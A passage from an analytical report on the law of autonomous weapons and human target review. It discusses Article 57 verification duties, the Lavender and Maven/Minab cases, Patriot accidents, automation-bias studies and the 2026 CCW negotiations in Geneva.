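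He applies the same reasoning to proportionality. He argues that nobody can weigh the harm around a target without knowing which target it is and where it is, so this rule, too, applies only after the weapon has chosen a target. The planners remain responsible, and he gives them three ways to comply. The weapon can send its data back to a person, which slows the attack. It can assess proportionality itself, which he thinks current systems cannot do. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it less useful.

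This extension is less convincing than the argument about verification. The proportionality rule concerns harm that "may be expected", and a commander can form an expectation about a crowded town before the weapon selects a target. That expectation will be rough, but it may be enough to show that the launch would be unlawful.

### Harpy and the SPICE-250

Sari applies the four parts to two arrangements based on real weapons. One is Harpy, an Israeli weapon that finds and attacks radars. The other uses technology from the SPICE-250, a precision-guided munition made by the Israeli company Rafael. The SPICE-250 compares its camera images with learned images of a type of target. A pilot normally assigns each one a particular target before release. Sari imagines a wider use, in which such a weapon searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows.

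| Part of the duty | Radar hunter (Harpy) | Camera-guided searcher (based on SPICE-250) |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People supply the signal library; the weapon senses emissions | People supply the target profiles; the weapon searches the area and detects candidates |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required confidence; the weapon measures the match | People set the required confidence; the weapon matches learned visual features |
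| Legal characterization | People, before launch | People, before launch, for each category |
| Singling out the target | The weapon, which then strikes at once | The weapon, which ranks the candidates, tracks one and confirms the match before striking |

People decide the target category in both cases, but they leave much more of the duty to the camera-guided weapon than to Harpy. Harpy detects a hostile radar by its emission, the same feature that puts the radar in the category, so it applies the humans' legal conclusion quite directly. The camera-guided weapon relies on visual features that tend to go with being a self-propelled gun, and a tracked excavator might share enough of them to be mistaken for one. The weapon also has to track the same vehicle from detection to impact, even if that vehicle drives behind a barn and out again.

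Weapons also differ in when they learn. Rafael describes its weapon as learning a target's characteristics before the strike, when people can still test what it has learned. If a weapon adjusted its own profiles or confidence thresholds after people had approved them, it would start to change what counts as a lawful target. Sari says it would then be harder to distinguish applying a legal characterization from making one.

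### Whether a machine may do the verifying

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first issued in October 2025 and updated that December, is the main statement of the view that people must decide. Its reasoning goes as follows:

1. The rules on attacks address human beings, "those who plan or decide", who remain accountable for their decisions.
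2. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but deciding whether an attack is lawful, including whether an object is a military objective, takes human judgement about the particular context.
3. An autonomous weapon, by definition, selects and engages targets without human intervention after activation.
4. People must therefore assess, at activation, the lawfulness of every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active.
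5. They can do this only under strict limits on the weapon's targets, area, duration and surroundings.

The fourth step depends on a view about when an attack begins. The ICRC considers that each attack begins when the weapon is activated, although it acknowledges that lawyers differ on this. It compares activation to laying a mine, where many of the rules on attacks apply long before anyone steps on the mine. To illustrate the fifth step, the ICRC says that a weapon that reacts to the sonar signature and shape of a certain enemy submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but one that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over may well strike the same model of truck carrying families away from the fighting.

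Even under this view, a person need only consider all the possible targets before launch. The ICRC also asks for supervision and the power to intervene, but mainly so that users can cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Sari makes two objections. First, he doubts that anyone can separate technical assessments from legal ones. A munition that matches a signal to its library is carrying out part of the Article 57 duty, a part that mixes fact and law. Second, he argues that because this duty concerns a specific object, people cannot complete it when they activate the weapon. Someone who insists that only humans may make legal assessments must therefore conclude that no autonomous weapon could comply. Some scholars, including Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, accept that conclusion. The ICRC does not, since it wants to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

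The ICRC has a possible answer to the second objection. If a commander has good reason to believe that every emitter of a certain type in a stretch of desert is a hostile radar, that belief covers each radar the munition might find, and little remains for the machine to judge. This answer works well in the desert but much less well where objects move and change their use, which is presumably why the ICRC wants to keep autonomous weapons away from such places. However, the ICRC also writes that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend the attack continues. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people must have settled everything by the time they activate the weapon.

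Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues the opposite side more bluntly, saying that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not reserve it for humans. In his view, the test should be the "best application possible" of the law, not the "best application humanly possible", so an army should use whichever applies the rules better, a person or a machine. He adds that states disagree so widely about human control that nobody can say the law already requires it.

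The point about disagreement is strong against anyone who claims a separate customary rule of human control. It is weaker against the ICRC, which argues about what the existing words mean, because a text can have a right reading even when people disagree about it. Jensen's main argument also depends on machines being able to do the analysis. He quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who asks how a system can learn which targets satisfy the legal principles when it needs precise labels and the principles are designed in a way that almost rules them out. Such labels exist for radars but may not exist for a requisitioned truck, however good the software is.

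The wording of the protocol does not settle the question. Sari points out that the French text of Article 57, unlike the English and the Spanish, is not limited to natural persons. That may be right, but a phrase that can cover a military staff or a government does not obviously cover a munition. On the other side, Damian Copeland argues that words such as "doubt" in the rule presuming civilian status require a human mind. Sari replies that a weapon complies with that rule if it holds fire whenever its confidence is too low. This seems right about the outcome, provided that a reasonable commander would accept the confidence threshold someone chose.

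The effect of deleting the human review clause depends on what the clause meant. If it was the December measure on human assessment, and meant only that a person must answer for the result, the deletion removed a reminder of existing law. The ICRC, Sari and Jensen all accept that requirement, and Jensen applies Article 57 to those who order autonomous weapons into battle. If the measure meant that only people may make the assessment, the deletion removed wording that could have supported the ICRC's side of an open dispute. If the clause required a person to approve each target, it went beyond what any of the three finds in existing law, and the negotiators removed a new safeguard. The ICRC concedes that states disagree about which limits follow from existing rules, and gives this as a reason to write a treaty.

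### A human check that is possible but slow

Much of the practical disagreement is over the meaning of "feasible". Several weapons treaties define it as what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Military considerations include the danger to troops sent to look, competing demands on surveillance aircraft, and which weapons are available. A check can therefore be physically possible but not feasible in the legal sense.

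Suppose a reviewer needs ninety seconds to receive an image of a self-propelled gun from the camera-guided munition and reply. If the gun will stay where it is for ten minutes, the army loses almost nothing by waiting. If it skipped the review, it could hardly say it had done everything feasible, at least if people spot errors the machine misses. Sari likewise writes that, other things being equal, the duty requires human involvement where humans can verify with more confidence than the machine. So his view is less permissive than his rejection of a categorical rule might suggest.

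If the gun drives off after one minute, it would escape before the same review was finished. Sari thinks the law can then allow the machine to perform all four parts alone if it can verify the target to the required level of certainty and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely harm to civilians. The second condition is easy to meet in an empty valley but probably not on a road full of refugees, where the army may have to let the gun go.

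States disagree on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. According to Sari, Norway's manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not lawful, France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty", and Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". The United States requires a good-faith belief and rules out "mere speculation". Sari prefers a standard that requires more certainty when a mistake would kill more people. Under that standard, a slow check is worth waiting for when the AI's choice of target is doubtful and civilians are near.

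An attacker need only do what is feasible to verify a target, but may not strike an object whose status is still in doubt. If a review would take too long and the machine's confidence level is too low, the law requires the attacker to hold fire.

The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse an army from precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon, even if the autonomous weapon leaves no time for review. If a drone with a live video link could have attacked the same gun and let a person intervene, the rules may require the army to use the drone. If the choice is between two autonomous weapons, the rules may require the one that people can quickly deactivate. Sari cites a similar view from the legal scholar William Boothby, who holds that an army should send a crewed mission if only that mission can meet the duty to verify.

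This comparison helps only if the army has another weapon available. If it has bought only munitions without data links, a human check will never be feasible. The ICRC would prevent this by having autonomous weapons designed so that users can monitor and stop them. Article 57 concerns the people who plan or decide upon an attack, so it affects earlier design and purchasing choices only indirectly. This makes the loss of the draft's references to design and development more serious.

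## Whether human review prevents mistaken strikes

Sari reads the law as generally requiring an army to use human reviewers wherever they can verify targets with more confidence than the machine can. No army appears to have published the share of wrong targets that its reviewers catch. The available evidence on whether reviewers do better is press accounts of software that proposes targets to officers, some older air-defence accidents, and a few experiments. Most of what outsiders know about people reviewing machine-selected targets comes from the use of this software, which the Geneva draft did not cover.

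### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli military system that combines intelligence about people in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the army had used it to mark suspected militants for killing. Its lists held up to 37,000 people, according to Fortune (2024), which could not verify the officers' claims.

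According to the investigation quoted by Longreads (2024), officers early in the war did not have to thoroughly examine why Lavender had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. The army knew at the time that Lavender made errors in roughly 10 percent of cases.

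Checking the target's sex would stop only mistaken attacks on women, since the officers assumed that Hamas fighters were men. But +972 also reported that Lavender had marked men who shared a name with a fighter or used a phone that had once belonged to one, and the check would not catch these mistakes.

The 10 percent error rate came from a manual check of several hundred of Lavender's targets, in which intelligence staff found 90 percent accuracy, according to the text of the investigation that iSideWith reposted. This suggests that reviewers with enough time could recognize many of the system's errors, but the army used the result to justify hasty reviews of the other targets. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, the lists would have included about 3,700 by mistake, though the army did not attack everyone on them. The rate covers only errors about whether a person belonged to a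 militant group, not strikes on the wrong house or the deaths of relatives and neighbours.

Israel's army, the IDF (2024), denies this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, it calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" and says that being listed in it is never enough to make someone a target. The IDF says an analyst must assess the intelligence, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must decide on the strike after weighing the expected civilian harm. In its 2024 reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist.

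Much of the army's statement describes what its procedures require, while the officers described what they did, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each target can still comply with a rule that a human must approve every one. The accounts do contradict each other on what Lavender is and whether its output alone was enough for an attack. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully test the claims without access to the systems, but that the evidence suggests the army valued speed over accuracy. The army says its tools reduce the risk of error, but it gives no error rate with or without them.

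### The school in Minab

American planners used the Maven Smart System when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar data and other intelligence, and can suggest targets. A chatbot helped identify nearly 1,000 targets, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by IANS. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the military struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Press accounts tend to confuse the number of targets identified with the number struck. Nobody has published the difference between the number proposed and the number struck, which would show how many targets reviewers refused. After a month, the number struck had reached 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was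 betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and Iranian state media reported higher figures, but there is no final count.

The school had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separated the two between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times, and the school had its own website. An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected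 its database entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a *Los Angeles Times* report.

People had reviewed the target repeatedly, but the review failed because they relied on an old record. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) discusses reports that officers had produced the strike coordinates from old data without checking current imagery.

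CNN's sources said that the targeting databases had flagged the intelligence on sites in Iran as severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these flags and approved the strikes. Two of them gave "expediency" as the reason, Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

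Sources disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably ordinary human error rather than new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. These interviewees said the compound had probably been on a list compiled over decades, whereas the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. They also thought that an internet search, or software that compares old and new satellite images, might have caught the mistake. In May, Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, still considered AI's part in the strike unclear. By November, O'Connor was citing media reports that listed over-reliance on AI among the causes.

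The evidence for stale intelligence is much stronger than the evidence that software picked the school, but AI could have contributed without picking it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI targeting systems can amplify existing failures. If planners process ten times as many targets in a day, each old entry probably gets less attention, and acting on a warning about old data becomes more inconvenient. Commanders can also rush at the start of a war without any AI, so "expediency" does not show whether AI contributed.

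In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and ruled out both an errant missile and damage from a strike on the compound next door. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that Washington rejected the mission's findings. If the mission is right, the mistake was in the choice of target, which is the kind of mistake a human check is supposed to catch.

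The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November. According to Cohen, its leaders had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review of the strike by early July. A US official told CNN that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. Without such checks, the one school known to be among some 1,000 targets gives only a minimum count of errors.

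Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Software now checks records that people compiled, which reverses the arrangement in the human review clause. The change is a sensible response to this particular failure.

### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system is closer to the weapons in the Geneva draft, because it can classify a target and fire at it without further human input. On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They queried the aircraft's identification equipment, got no reply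 and fired.

The British board of inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognizing false alarms. The crew also lacked a wider picture of the air traffic, partly because their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States. Human approval did not prevent the mistake because the crew had little information to check the system's output against.

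On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the Patriot system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, and the system fired because it was in automatic mode. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board recommended more operator involvement. Requiring the crew to approve the shot might have saved the Navy pilot, although a crew trained to trust the software might well have approved it.

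People can also make errors that the machine has not. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor recalls that investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that people sometimes accept a machine's mistakes, and experiments can measure how often, though in artificial conditions. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 1999) reports an early experiment with students in a simple flight simulator. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97 percent of certain events. Students with an aid responded correctly to only 59 percent of the same events when the aid failed to point them out. When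 the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested something closer to a military decision in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). In two experiments with 558 participants, people briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, had to remember which was which, and decided whether to launch a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from roughly 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

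The robot in the experiment was designed to give worthless advice. Nobody would buy a real targeting system that wasn't usually right, so a reviewer who defers to one will often reach the correct answer. The experiment is still good evidence that people give up correct judgements under mild pressure from a machine, which a reviewer must not do when the machine is wrong.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty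 of the task and people's confidence in themselves and in the AI also affected the results.

A short introduction to a targeting system might therefore make officers more likely to trust it too much than no introduction would. But Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew about AI and did not assign them to training, so some other difference between them could explain the pattern. Their participants were also members of the public, who risked nothing by being wrong. Trained officers may do better, although the Patriot crews were also trained.

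### Weapons that strike without review

Measuring what a human check adds would require comparing errors with and without it. There is too little evidence on weapons that choose and strike targets without review to make that comparison, even from Ukraine, where both armies use AI-equipped drones. In many of these drones, the operator still picks the target, and software takes over for the final approach, when jamming may cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS reported that autonomous navigation could raise the share of successful strikes from between 10 and 20 percent to around 70 or 80 percent. That share measures how often a drone reaches its target, so it does not show how often software would choose the wrong one.

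*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer builds such systems, but this is one person's opinion about a strike in another war. Good figures would be hard to collect. The drone usually destroys itself, few neutral witnesses go near the front, and investigators can rarely tell from wreckage whether the pilot or the software made the final choice.

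The best-known case from elsewhere has the same weakness. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that drones and autonomous weapons such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2 had "hunted down" retreating fighters in Libya. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own targets on that occasion, or whom it had hit. Claims that strikes without human review are more or less prone to mistakes than reviewed ones are mostly extrapolation.

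### The reviewers' workload and the errors that remain

If software proposes 1,000 targets in a day, about the number reported for Iran, one person could review them all in 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each, the time reported for Lavender. At ten minutes each, the review would take 167 hours of work, which would require 21 people in eight-hour shifts, with seven on duty at a time.

That is a small staff for a military with thousands of intelligence analysts. Three desks would have been enough over the first month in Iran, when the average was closer to 430 targets a day. A thorough check might take four hours per target, which would require 167 desks on the first day. Staffing is a real obstacle at that level, but it can't explain why anyone would spend only 20 seconds on a check. The more likely reason is to avoid delay, which matters far less for a building that has been on a list for years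 than for a moving truck.

The number of wrong targets that pass review is N × e × (1 − c), where N is the number of targets the AI proposes, e is the share that are wrong, and c is the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch. If the AI proposes 1,000 targets, a tenth of them are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones, 50 wrong targets pass review.

| Review of 1,000 proposals, 100 of them wrong | Wrong targets approved | Sound targets refused |
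|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| One reviewer who catches half the errors | 50 | 0 |
| A second who catches half of the rest, using other information | 25 | 0 |
| A second who uses the same records and misses the same errors | 50 | 0 |
| One reviewer who catches nine errors in ten | 10 | 0 |
| One reviewer who judges 70 percent of all targets correctly | 30 | 270 |

The final row assumes a reviewer about as accurate as Holbrook's participants were before the robot spoke. This reviewer is less accurate than the software, which is right 90 percent of the time, but approves only 30 of the 100 wrong targets because a reviewer can refuse strikes but cannot add any. The reviewer also refuses 270 lawful targets. A commander who sees that many refusals will be tempted to tell reviewers to trust the machine more, and the number of wrong strikes would then rise again.

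These numbers are illustrative. The error rate comes from a sample of people in Gaza and may be far too high or too low for buildings in Iran, and nobody has measured how many errors real reviewers catch.

### What a reviewer needs

Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that officers reviewing AI-generated targets have very little time. More time would help, but it would not be enough on its own. In August 2021 American forces watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours before a strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Lawfare lists the strike among earlier misidentifications. An Air Force investigation attributed the mistake partly to confirmation bias. The observers had decided early that the driver was a militant, and they misinterpreted what they saw in the hours that followed.

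Independent information probably matters more, as the third and fourth rows of the table suggest. In Minab it could have come from a recent satellite image, the school's website, or someone whose job was to look for reasons not to strike. The Pentagon had such people, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its civilian-harm staff by 90 percent, according to an *Economist* investigation that Hvylya cites, and Central Command's team was down to a third of its former strength. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that this retreat has contributed to more civilian casualties. Nobody can show that a full team would have noticed the school, but noticing that a site had changed was part of its work.

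Old records would also affect an autonomous weapon whose crew make all their decisions before launch. A commander who excludes schools and clinics from a search area needs a map that shows them. If the map is seven years old, like the imagery reportedly used for the Minab strike, a commander who sets the boundary carefully can still send the weapon to a school.

A reviewer who spots a problem must also be able to stop the strike. The warnings about Iranian targets reached people with that power, who went ahead because no rule made an unresolved warning block approval. Habits also matter. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared the US army's Patriot with the navy's Aegis. They found that, with similar automation, the army relied more on the machine by default while the navy kept its crews more actively in charge. The comparison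 is useful but imperfect, because ships and land batteries face different threats, and an Aegis ship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Finally, a reviewer has to know why the system proposed a target. If Lavender had shown an officer that it marked a man because of a second-hand phone, the officer might have dismissed the match within a minute. Given only a name, the officer can check only whether the person is a man. This is why the explainability wording removed from the Geneva draft mattered in practice. But in the civilian experiments reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Showing reviewers the intercepted call or dated photograph itself would probably be safer than showing them a justification written by the software.

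## What governs human checks after the deletion

The report that delegates adopted on 4 September is not binding, and would not have been even if it had kept the human review clause. The deletion can matter only if governments later draft an instrument from the text or cite it as evidence of what 128 states could agree on. In the meantime, whether a person checks a target before a strike depends on the existing duty to verify targets and on each army's own orders.

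### The standing of the September report

In den Bosch presented the report a week after its adoption and read out its two recommendations for the November review conference, according to the United Nations transcript. The parties should "consider and endorse" the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and should decide by consensus how the Group would continue. Endorsement would give the elements some political weight, but the "without prejudice" wording left every government free to reopen them.

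Panama's delegate told the same meeting that the elements were "of course, not binding" and that nobody could interpret them in a way that conflicts with existing obligations. Panama wanted the conference only to take note of them, which is weaker than endorsing them. The gaps it regretted included ethical considerations and practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. The description of the missing guidance fits the measure that probably contained the human review clause.

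The conference endorsed the elements, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the final document posted by the UN's disarmament office. Other accounts of the conference do not mention the endorsement.

According to the same report's summary of the surviving measures, states should operate these weapons under responsible human command and control, limit the scale, target types, duration and area of operations, and be able to deactivate or neutralize a weapon where feasible. The summary does not mention a human assessment of legal obligations. If it is complete, the first measure was cut to little more than its opening words on the chain of command, as Russia and Israel had requested on 1 September. A newspaper summary can leave things out, but this one strengthens the case that the human assessment was the clause the *Post*'s sources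 meant.

The rule limiting a system's changes to its own mission parameters was apparently deleted too. Türkiye's delegate still cited it on the last Friday, but a week later France's delegate listed such limits among the points missing from the report.

The final version also seems to have changed the characterization of autonomous weapons. According to 日本時事新聞, it now excludes a weapon when the people behind an attack determine both the specific target and the timing. This partly addresses Brazil's worry that a government could exempt a weapon just by naming a target in advance. But if an operator approved a target just before the strike, the weapon would arguably still fall outside the category for that attack.

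Any government can propose the human assessment again, but it would need the consent of Russia and Israel, which asked for the assessment to be deleted, and of the United States, which wanted to replace it. Until September the measure was in the chair's draft, so its opponents had to argue for removing it. They have the same formal veto now, but it is easier to defend a text that everyone has adopted than to add to it. The same advantage protects the provisions that survived, since a government that now wanted to delete the limits on duration and area would be going back on a report it had joined.

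### The push for a negotiating mandate

The governments that wanted a treaty sought negotiations before fixing the text. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that an expert group negotiate a new protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the proposal contained no specific prohibitions or restrictions and that negotiators were to build on the September elements. In a working paper dated 13 November, the seven governments said that the remaining issues belonged in the negotiations and did not need another round of discussion. Austria and Panama, which had complained about the deletions, were thus prepared to start without the human assessment and argue for it later.

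Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed a slower timetable on 23 October. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) covers his draft mandate.

The United States submitted a paper on 4 November arguing for a non-binding instrument. It argued that governments could apply one without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology and military practice change. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on autonomous weapons. The mandate it proposed would have lasted five years, until the next review conference in 2031.

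| Proposal | Document to be drafted | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | New protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

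Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Support for negotiations was still broad. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count at mid-conference, though Jurist, a legal news site, describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. The *Guardian* put the number pushing for new law at more than 100, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

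### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the closed-door bargaining. Løvold favours a treaty, and some of what he reports is hallway talk, but he follows the changes in wording almost hour by hour.

By Thursday evening, delegations had put the main parts of the proposed mandate in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon, a new proposal called for a "framework protocol". Few delegates seem to have understood the term, since the CCW is itself a framework convention.

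During the night the majority made one concession after another. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At around two in the morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. The parties agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, and the meeting ended shortly before five on Saturday 21 November.

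Løvold repeats hallway talk that the head of the Russian delegation said Moscow had given him no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. That might have been true, or a convenient way to avoid arguing about the substance. According to Jurist, Russia argued publicly that existing international humanitarian law governs these weapons.

The accounts agree less about the United States. Stanciuc attributes the failure to Russia, whereas Jurist names both countries. A Swissinfo report, reposted by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, lists the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate. The United States had argued against a binding text, and the result was close to its preferences on meeting days and legal form. But Russia made the last recorded refusals, over "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". In September, the American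 role had been better documented than the Russian one.

None of these accounts mentions a state trying to restore the human review clause. Delegates had little occasion to try, because they spent the week on the mandate rather than the content of an instrument. Switzerland had said in September that the elements lost from the report "should therefore remain part of our consideration", which left the subject open but did not name the clause. Much of the bargaining was closed, so a request that failed early could have gone unreported.

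### What the Group can do until 2028

The Group previously had to formulate elements of an instrument, and it must now draft the instrument itself. According to 日本時事新聞, the adopted mandate requires the Group to examine how existing IHL applies to autonomous weapons, which measures help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. The Group will meet on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and report to the parties in 2028. The report must recommend whether they should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

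Switzerland's foreign ministry called this "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are defensible. The CCW has not previously gone as far as drafting an instrument on this subject. But the Group adopts its report by consensus, so one government can prevent it from recommending a protocol, just as one government prevented negotiations in November.

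The first two questions in the mandate are a reasonable route for restoring the human assessment. The US delegation said in September that future work should clarify "what specific measures states should implement" to support compliance. It had also said that assessing a weapon's anticipated effects is always necessary. If the US holds to that view, it would probably accept a recommendation that commanders make such an assessment, and Russia would be the main obstacle. The words "by a human" would be harder to restore. A rule requiring someone to approve each target would be new law, so it would have to come under the third question, and it would face the objections about air defence and jamming again.

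Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that join it. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, adopted in 1995, had 111 parties in May 2026, fewer than the convention's 128. The United States or Russia could in principle allow a protocol to be adopted and then not join it. Neither showed any sign in November of wanting to do so, perhaps because a widely accepted protocol can put pressure on governments that have not joined.

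### Routes around the veto

Campaigners have looked to the UN General Assembly for years because it decides by vote, so no single government can stop it from opening treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* noted that 164 states had backed the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. It also argued that supporters of a long CCW mandate hoped to keep the subject away from the Assembly.

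So far the UN General Assembly has used its votes to press the CCW's parties to act. Its resolution of 1 December 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, called on them to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". It stressed "the importance of the role of humans in the use of force" without specifying when people must act. It also affirmed that human rights law applies to these weapons, a broader legal framework than the one kept in Geneva nine months later.

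On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a draft resolution urging the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The vote is strong evidence of support for negotiating but weaker evidence of support for leaving the CCW, because the draft addressed the CCW's own parties.

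A blocked arms negotiation has moved to the General Assembly before. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a UN conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus, and the General Assembly adopted the same text by vote a few days later. Unlike the negotiators in 2013, supporters of rules on autonomous weapons do not have a finished treaty to put to a vote.

A treaty negotiated through the Assembly could include a human check even if the United States and Russia objected, but neither would have to join. For some states, their absence would defeat the purpose of the treaty. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate in November, yet its delegate warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere and said that several competing forums would deepen divisions. India and South Korea also warned against fragmentation, and Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive.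 Ireland or Austria might reasonably answer that a strong rule for a hundred states is worth more than a weak one for all states, though the strong rule would be worth less to civilians in a war fought by states that stayed out.

Panama's delegate mentioned another possibility, Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. Calling the conference would not require Russia's consent, but the conference would probably still follow the CCW's practice of deciding by consensus when adopting anything.

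### The Pentagon's directive

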